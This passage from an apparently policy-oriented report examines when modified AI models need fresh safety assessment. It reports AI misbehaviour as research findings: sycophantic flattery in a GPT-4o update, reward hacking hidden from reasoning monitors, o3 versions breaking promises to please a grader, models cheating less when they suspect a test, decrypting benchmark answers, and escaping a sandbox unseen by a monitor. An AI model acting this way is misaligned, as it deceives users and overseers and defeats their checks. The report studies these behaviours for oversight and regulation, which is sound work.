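Domingues and colleagues tried to remove these problems by testing eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with a single procedure. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any item from the field the model was trained in. They measured capability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, so a single score would be a poor way to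 decide whether a change matters.

These controls are reassuring for the hospital-software company if its notes are accurate. Wang and colleagues also found that natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But harmless data can still cause broad misalignment. In *Position*, a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave 5.88% misaligned answers, and another fine-tuned on scatological preferences gave 4.52%. Those percentages exclude incoherent answers, which made up about a quarter of the first model's total, so the training had clearly damaged that model in other ways too.

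### Why so little data is enough

The best-supported explanation is that the model already learned the bad behaviour during pre-training, by learning to imitate the many villains, con artists and bullies in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens this tendency without teaching the model anything new.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of the ten corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

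In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a stricter test that blocked a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning, so that the model could not represent the persona while it learned. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%, so the intervention probably did not work just by disturbing the training.

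Domingues and colleagues still consider the cause contested. Other researchers point to the intent implied by the training data, or to properties of the training process, and each group has used different models and data. But if the persona account is right, the size of a change in behaviour has little to do with the amount of training needed to produce it, and no compute threshold will separate safe updates from unsafe ones.

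### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The experiments above deliberately used wrong or strange data. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was an ordinary product release, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update went wrong. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. The April version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and this time it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main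 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks:

- Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health. Tests for deception and false statements existed, but OpenAI used them mainly to track progress.
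- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style.

No release test measured sycophancy. The user trial was also badly suited to finding it, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rating, which the update had trained the model to earn. OpenAI relied on the good quantitative results despite its testers' unease.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users found that ChatGPT flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

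Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been in use for up to five days, in a product that had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch and changed its release review. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who opted in to give feedback. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

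This was a sensible response, and it moved OpenAI away from using the size of a change to decide how carefully to review a release. But OpenAI changed its internal process voluntarily. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer could still argue that making a model flatter users more does not undermine its case that a systemic risk is acceptable, and so requires no new assessment.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

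OpenAI's users could see what was wrong, but other changes make a model's faults harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning, partly by automated means, to check whether a model is cheating.

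Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on reward hacking from Google's safety report. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

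If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while the number of silent hacks quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The experiment shows that a training mistake can weaken a control argument that relies on reading the model's reasoning, and that the most obvious measure can improve while this happens. It does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts, because the run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

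### Versions of o3 that sided with the grader

A model can also behave well for a reason that will not last. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developer intends or to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Both aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

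To separate them, the researchers took saved versions from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run without safety training. They made two copies of each version. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The copies broke the promise this often:

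| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. On 14 tests of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use, later versions also agreed more with the grader on average, though the trend varied by test.

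The result is limited because the researchers did not test the finished o3, whose safety training might have reduced the effect. o3 was also becoming more capable during the run, so a capability trigger might well have required a new assessment. But measuring its abilities again would not have revealed this change, and ordinary tests of behaviour might have missed it too, because a model that tries to please its grader will be honest in a test if it believes the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also expect the trait to be hard to train away, because training has nothing to penalise when the model correctly guesses what the grader wants.

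### When it is enough to catch the problem and reverse it

A developer could reply that it doesn't need a new safety argument for every small update, because it can usually notice such shifts quickly and undo them. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, and that the toxic persona feature could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers.

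The evidence that misaligned models can be repaired is weaker than it first looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. This suggests that emergent misalignment is itself fragile, but a developer can hardly rely on a repair that further training may undo. In the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty only lowered the misaligned share from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which an attempted cure hid the problem, so that the model passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

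Even a perfect repair helps only after somebody has noticed the fault. When the developer runs the chatbot itself, catching and reversing the change is probably good enough for faults such as an irritating tone, excessive flattery or needless refusals. These faults appear in millions of conversations, users complain about them, and most instances do little damage. Reversing the change is less satisfactory when the user is ill or in crisis. For example, restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on the faulty update's advice.

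Reversing an update after release offers almost no protection when the model helps with mass-casualty weapons, because the people who benefit from a weakened refusal will not report it, and one success may be enough to cause mass casualties. Reversal also works poorly for an agent that hides its shortcuts or behaves well only when it expects to be graded, because the developer may see nothing wrong until the agent has done serious damage. In these cases the developer needs to check refusals and behaviour before releasing the update, even if it adds little or nothing to the model's abilities.

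Reversing an update also requires the developer to still control the model. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day because it ran the model on its own servers, but a developer cannot replace copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

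## How can a change in capability be measured, and when do small changes go unnoticed?

Testers can give both versions of a model the same tasks and measure the difference in their results. This is more direct than counting compute, but it takes more work, and nobody has established how large a difference should call for a new assessment. Small changes are easiest to miss when a developer compares each version only with the one before it, or when the gain is in a narrow field that few test questions cover.

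### The distance between two versions

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for the EU in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The Commission reports that their work informed its guidelines, but the guidelines use compute rather than behaviour to decide when a modified model is new.

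Pacchiardi and colleagues start with a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad abilities. The scores come from 16,108 tasks that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) assembled in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Each task is rated on 18 scales for how much it demands of the model, for example in logical reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For simplicity, Pacchiardi and colleagues use only the four domains in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a related proposal for deciding which models are general-purpose.

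If oᵢ is the original model's score in domain i and aᵢ is the altered model's, the two main ways to measure the distance are:

L1 distance = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + … + |oₙ − aₙ|

L∞ distance = the largest of |o₁ − a₁|, |o₂ − a₂|, …, |oₙ − aₙ|

Here n is the number of domains, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. In this invented example, edit A greatly improves one ability and edit B slightly improves all four:

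| Domain | Original | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| L1 distance from the original | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| L∞ distance from the original | | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 1.0, a regulator using L1 would treat both models as new, while one using L∞ would treat only the first that way.

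Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts changes in every domain and accumulates successive changes in the same direction. If one update raises reasoning by 0.6 and the next raises comprehension by 0.6, the L1 distance grows to 1.2 while the L∞ distance stays at 0.6. L∞ is more useful for spotting a jump in a single ability, which may be what makes a model dangerous.

Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses. A model that lost 1.2 points through crude pruning is as far from the original as one that gained 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing abilities is much easier than adding them, so a regulator who relied on distance alone might spend much of its time on models that had only lost abilities. Counting only the gains would be a better way to find models that may have become more dangerous.

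### A gain in one dangerous speciality

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model on virology. None of the four domains is knowledge of biology. If 1% of the 16,108 tasks concern viruses, and the model's success rate on those rises from 40% to 90%, its overall success rate rises by only half a percentage point. The profile would hardly change, even though the model had become far more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

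Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation. They recommend profiles for regulators who want to detect broad changes, not for those concerned about a few specific tasks. They also think using four domains loses little sensitivity. That view is reasonable for judging whether a general-purpose model has become a different general-purpose model, but not for judging whether it has crossed a biological threshold.

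Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a dual trigger for systemic risk that combines capability measures with safety benchmarks. This would help if the benchmarks covered the field where the model had improved. A test with 200 virology questions would easily detect the 50-point gain that the general profile missed.

### Agreement on individual answers

Two versions can get the same score while answering many questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, a measure introduced by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. For multiple-choice questions, it is:

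CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × (1 ÷ |D|) × Σₓ 1 ÷ (|O(x)| − 1)

The symbols mean:

- D is the set of questions, and |D| is how many there are.
- x is one question, O(x) is its set of answer options, and |O(x)| is the number of options.
- Σₓ adds up over all questions, and Σₒ over all the options o for a question.
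- p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to option o.
- p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct option.

The observed agreement, c_obs, is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so, because both were right or both happened to make the same mistake. CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for less agreement than chance.

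Suppose both versions are right on 80% of four-option questions and always give their chosen answer a probability of 1. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. If they choose the same answer 95% of the time, CAPA is 0.86. If they choose the same answer 70% of the time, CAPA is 0.13, although both still score 80% on the test.

The full measure can understate how similar two models are when they are unsure of their answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 70% on every question, and each of the three wrong options 10%. If we compare it with an exact copy of itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. A regulator that called a model new whenever CAPA fell below a fixed threshold could therefore classify an unmodified copy as new. It could avoid this by first measuring how well the original agrees with itself.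 It could also count only each model's top answer, though Pacchiardi and colleagues report that this version predicts the effects of a change less well.

CAPA can focus on a narrow field because the tester chooses the questions. But the result depends heavily on that choice, and covering every field would take a very large number of tests, so Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles. CAPA also does not show whether the altered model is better or worse. If a new version answered the easier questions exactly as before but solved many more of the hardest ones, agreement could stay high even though its capability had risen considerably.

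The evidence for CAPA comes mostly from comparisons between different models, not between a model and its fine-tuned version. Goel and colleagues found, for example, that models give higher marks to models whose answers resemble their own, and that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. A newly trained model might therefore agree closely with its predecessor, so a regulator should be careful about treating high agreement as a sign that two versions are the same model.

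A capability profile might miss a change in a model's tendencies, and so might CAPA on ordinary exam questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues left a profile of tendencies for future work, and some of them helped develop one in Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More ability normally helps with a task, but too much or too little of a tendency can hurt. For instance, a very cautious model turns down good bets, and a reckless one accepts bad ones. The researchers therefore give each task a range within which a tendency leads to success.

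Researchers tested models for four tendencies: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and willingness to answer beyond their knowledge. These tendencies predicted differences in performance between models with similar capability profiles, and capabilities and tendencies together predicted performance better than either alone. This is good evidence that testers can measure tendencies systematically, but willingness to help an attacker was not among the four.

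### Estimating the change without testing it

Running thousands of tasks for every modification would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest proxies, such as the cost or compute of the modification, the amount and variety of its data, and the number of weights changed. Somebody would first have to show that a proxy actually predicts changes in behaviour. They propose a procedure for this:

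1. Choose one method of modification and the quantities that describe it.
2. Apply it to several models, varying those quantities systematically.
3. Measure how far each altered model's capability profile is from the original's.
4. Set a threshold for the proxy only if it predicts that distance well enough.

One proposal for quantisation is to store a model's weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits each and measure how the profile changes. This might work well because the number of bits describes most of what was done to the model. The same approach is less promising for fine-tuning, because two datasets of the same size can have very different effects, as the s1 experiment showed.

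Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures because they consider that mainly a policy choice and lacked data on how many models each possible threshold would affect. Those are fair reasons for technical advisers to stop there, but the hospital-software company from the earlier examples could then measure an L1 distance of 0.7 and still not know whether it had made a new model. It would also be unclear how that distance relates to danger until somebody had compared such distances with the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

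Another approach in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines several benchmarks into one index and takes its threshold from a reference model. A threshold of "at least as capable as this model" is easier to interpret than a distance of 1.0. But a single index would be even less likely than a four-part profile to reveal a narrow gain.

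### Small updates that add up

Each of these measures needs a baseline. Suppose a developer must do a full assessment whenever effective compute reaches four times the baseline, and each update multiplies effective compute by 1.4.

| Update | Multiple of the previous release | Multiple of the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
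| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4, so a full assessment is due |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous release, it never has to do another full assessment, even though by the tenth update the model has about 29 times the original's effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the fifth update arrives after about nine months, so this could happen within an ordinary product cycle.

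Using the last fully assessed model as the baseline solves most of this problem. But the fifth update takes the model past the fourfold threshold to 5.4 times the baseline, which matters if staff or customers use that update before the assessment is finished. With updates of this size, the model could reach 5.6 times the baseline (4 × 1.4) when the rule applies, which a sixfold safety margin would cover. With updates of 1.6 times, it could reach 6.4 times the baseline, which the margin would not cover.

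This baseline also creates more work for the developer, which has to keep the assessed version and retest it whenever its testing methods improve. Otherwise, higher scores from better testing would look like an increase in the model's capability. The developer also has to count a version as "fully assessed" only after a thorough assessment. If a brief check could reset the baseline, new versions would in effect be compared with the previous release again.

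Keeping the original model as a permanent baseline would be too strict. From the fifth update onwards, every release would be more than four times the original, so even a trivial change would require a full assessment.

Agreement on individual answers can decline in the same way. Suppose each of five updates changes a model's answers to a different 4% of four-option questions, while its accuracy stays at 80%. CAPA, calculated from top answers only, is about 0.88 between successive versions but only 0.42 between the first and last, which differ on 20% of questions.

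Choosing a fair baseline is harder when different companies make the changes. Suppose the threshold is an L1 distance of 1.0, and three companies modify an open-weight model in turn, each adding 0.4 in the same direction. None reaches the threshold if each compares its model with the version it received. But the third company's model is 1.2 from the original, so if the original is the baseline, that company would have to assess its model even though it made no larger a change than the other two.

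The third company might not know what the others had done, but they could each publish the distance they had measured. A model's L1 distance from the original can never exceed the sum of the distances between successive versions, so the third company could add these up to get an upper limit. If the total were below 1.0, it would not need to test the original. If the total were higher, it would have to measure the distance from the original directly, because some of the changes might have cancelled out. Adding up the figures would take little work, but one missing or false figure would make the total useless.

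When several companies modify a model in turn, the last fully assessed version will usually be the original developer's release, because modifiers seldom have to do full assessments. A fair rule could make the third company responsible for starting an assessment and require the others to supply their test results.

### Why tests can miss a crossing

The measured difference between two versions of a model depends on how well testers bring out the abilities of each. Suppose an old and a new model both complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks with simple prompts, but with good tools the old one completes 35% and the new one 70%. Testers who used only simple prompts would conclude that nothing had changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how far testers should include tools and other parts of the surrounding system, so testers who build a profile could make the same mistake.

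Chance also obscures small gains. If two versions each have a true success rate of 50% and take separate tests of 200 questions, their scores can differ by almost 10 percentage points. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question considerably reduces the effect of chance. If one version is right and the other wrong on only a tenth of the questions, chance will usually produce a gap of no more than about four points.

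Chance can also make an unchanged model look different. Suppose each of the four scores in a profile has a standard error of 0.1. If testers profile the same model twice, the L1 distance between the two results will average about 0.45, because the measure adds up the errors regardless of direction. A threshold of 0.4 would usually classify the model as changed even though it was not.

A test becomes less sensitive once a model can answer nearly everything on it. In a standard statistical model of testing, the chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. With typical settings, one extra unit of ability raises that chance from 50% to 73% on a task at the model's level, but only from 98% to 99% on a task four units easier. DeepSeek-R1 already scored 97.3% on MATH500 in early 2025, so that test could hardly show whether a later model was slightly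 better or far better.

Leaked answers can inflate scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A higher score obtained this way does not show that the model has become better at research, but decrypting the answers is evidence of a different and possibly more worrying ability.

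### Models that suspect a test

Some models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

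According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. That figure does not measure how much its behaviour changed as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same criticism of Anthropic's own assessment, which reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

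*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of the possible effect on comparisons between versions. Two Claude models faced a task that tempted them to cheat. In half the trials, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
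|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update seems to have reduced cheating by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 points with it. This result is tentative and comes from a single artificial task, but it shows how an update can change both a model's behaviour and how reliably a test measures it.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), two OpenAI researchers compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.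 A new version that guesses a test's purpose better than its predecessor did may therefore score differently even if its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Further training can make a model more aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, puts the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Open-weight models have also become more aware of tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

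AISI also measured whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. Still, a developer that had shown its monitor was adequate for an earlier model could not assume it would work as well for this one.

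Most of this evidence concerns behaviour rather than ability. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills would be a more serious problem for a capability threshold, because the developer might never realise the model had crossed it.

### Safety margins

One remedy is a safety margin, such as the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. But if effective compute grows ninefold a year, that margin means applying stronger safeguards about ten months before they are strictly necessary. During that time, the developer may have to restrict useful work or delay releases.

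A safety margin large enough for any one error can be too small for several combined. Suppose tests underestimate a model's ability by the equivalent of a doubling in effective compute, and later updates multiply effective compute by just under four before the next assessment. The combined error is nearly eightfold, which exceeds a sixfold margin.

Choosing a margin for other people's modifications is even harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to calculate in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubt that anyone will find one soon. A margin based on the developer's own worst-case fine-tuning covers only the methods the developer has tried or can reasonably anticipate, and it doesn't support a safety argument that relies on refusals.

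### Scheduled re-testing

Developers can also test at fixed intervals, however little the model seems to have changed. This detects capability gains that have built up over small updates, as well as gains from new techniques that draw more ability out of unchanged weights.

If one round of tests takes the Code of Practice's minimum of 20 business days, a developer testing every three months would spend almost a third of the year testing. Some of that time would go into testing models that had not changed. Tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because answers leak and models learn to recognise the questions.

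Scheduled testing misses changes that happen between tests. It is also of little use for most fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, because their makers often lack the money or a reason to keep testing them. It would be more practical for the original developer to periodically fine-tune its own model with the latest methods and re-test it. One such test could reveal a danger shared by thousands of modified versions.

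### Cheap screening tests

Screening tests could show which modified models need a full assessment. Suppose ten of 1,000 modified models are dangerous, and a screening test detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 59 models, nine of them dangerous. Assessors would have 94% fewer models to assess fully, but the test would miss one dangerous model.

Zhou and colleagues found that a small sample of their 16,108 tasks gives results consistent with the full set, so a general capability profile requires much less testing. They shortened the set mainly by removing tasks with similar demands. But a question about viruses and one about ceramics may make similar demands on a model, and only the virus question would help to detect a dangerous speciality. A profile based on the shortened set therefore needs a separate set of questions for each dangerous field.

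*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tests a new model for changes in behaviour, using recent real conversations with identifying details removed. The new model writes a fresh answer in each conversation, and OpenAI checks the answers for problems. Because the conversations are real, they give the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with about 100,000 public ones. It used them to test five of its models for 19 kinds of bad behaviour and compared the results with its estimates from real use. It warned that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures because people now use AI differently.

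Replaying conversations can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

The hospital-software company could screen its clinical model by sending it and the original model the same prompts. On 200 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 99% to 80% would be obvious, because the number answered would rise from about two to 40. But if the clinical model scored three percentage points higher on 200 virology questions, the company could not tell whether the model had improved or the difference was due to chance.

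## Can a safety argument be amended for a change instead of rewritten?

A developer can keep the structure of a safety argument and every claim that the change doesn't affect, and re-argue only the rest. This works well when the developer replaces a filter or moves to new servers. It saves much less work when the developer retrains the model, because training can alter almost anything the model does, so most of the tests have to be repeated. US medical device regulators offer another option that may suit AI better, which is to approve a set of future changes in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass.

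### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the safety case in older industries as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. They criticise AI developers for using it mainly to justify a release. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument. An argument that consists only of tests on one finished model is also the hardest to amend, because a new version puts every result in doubt.

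To amend a safety argument, a developer needs a record of what each part depends on. A safety case usually divides one main claim into smaller ones, each with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues found a published example of an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supported that claim. Anyone who later changed the system would struggle to tell whether the old evidence still applied.

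*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that does this tracing for conventional systems. Its inputs are the system before and after the change, a record of the differences, the safety case, and a map linking parts of the system to parts of the case. The algorithm follows the links and marks each element of the case as "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". It can also follow chains of dependence, so that when a test result is in doubt, the claim it supports and the larger claim above that are treated as in doubt too.

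Engineers still do much of the work of amending a safety argument by hand. The usual steps, according to Jaradat and Graydon's *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), are checking that the evidence still supports the claims, that the argument covers any new safety requirements, and that its logic holds. *ACCESS* (2024) cited a finding that engineers still managed the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of the links. Newer tools use machine learning or language processing to find the affected parts, according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), though one method still relies on a person to remove false alarms.

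Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as using software to help developers revise the safety argument over time and to link its claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. One indicator might be the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter. If that share rose above a set limit, the software would flag the claim that relies on the filter.

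This is useful because an argument can fail while the model stays the same. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions new jailbreaks and attack steps that become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. But an indicator is useful only if it counts the right thing, as Google's training run with the misapplied penalty showed.

Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, that the indicators stayed within preset limits, and that someone approved the revised argument.

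The benchmark comparison can miss a real increase in risk. Suppose the old version answers 2 of 200 dangerous requests and the new one answers 8. That difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, yet attackers may now get help four times as often. For a different kind of case, Lee and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which requires the developer to show that any increase in risk is smaller than a margin set in advance. That test would suit updates too. If the margin were one percentage point and both versions really answered 1% of such requests, the developer would need roughly 1,200 prompts per version for a good chance of passing. That margin would still allow the number of dangerous answers to almost double.

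### One update, claim by claim

Suppose the company in the earlier example offers its March model only through its own service, and its safety argument has the five claims below. In June the company trains the model further on programming and changes nothing else.

| Claim in the March argument | Evidence | Mark in June | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a long attack on a network | A red team fine-tuned it, and it failed all ten test attacks | Recheck | Repeats the fine-tuning and the attacks |
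| It cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | The fine-tuned model failed the laboratory planning tasks | Recheck | Repeats the tasks |
| It refuses 99% of dangerous requests | 1,200 test prompts | Recheck | Sends the prompts to both versions |
| The input filter blocks most dangerous requests | Tests on recorded requests | Reuse | Confirms that nobody has changed the filter |
| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | A security audit | Reuse | Confirms that the servers are the same |

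Now suppose the June version succeeds in three of the ten attacks. That makes the claim false, so the company cannot just update a number. It needs a different argument, perhaps that its monitoring would catch and stop such an attack, and new tests to support it.

The problem may also affect a claim marked for reuse. If the security auditors assumed that only ordinary criminals would want the weights, their audit may no longer be good enough, since a model that can attack networks could interest a foreign government. The company would notice this only if the auditors had written the assumption down.

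So tracing spared the company from re-examining two claims at most, and all three claims about the model itself needed new tests. An engineer who changes the seats in an aircraft can show that the engines are unaffected, but a training run can change every weight in a model, and nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from its weights. The company also can't assume that programming data affects only programming, since researchers have made models broadly misaligned by training them on insecure code.

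If the company had replaced the input filter instead, it would have had to recheck little more than the claim about the filter. Tracing therefore helps most with changes outside the model, although giving the model new tools can undermine claims about what it cannot do. Feakins and colleagues would also warn against treating the parts of the argument as independent. They object to a separate safety case for pre-training, for example, because the stages of development affect one another.

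### How US regulators approve changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a major change to a device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For devices that need full premarket approval, the rule covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

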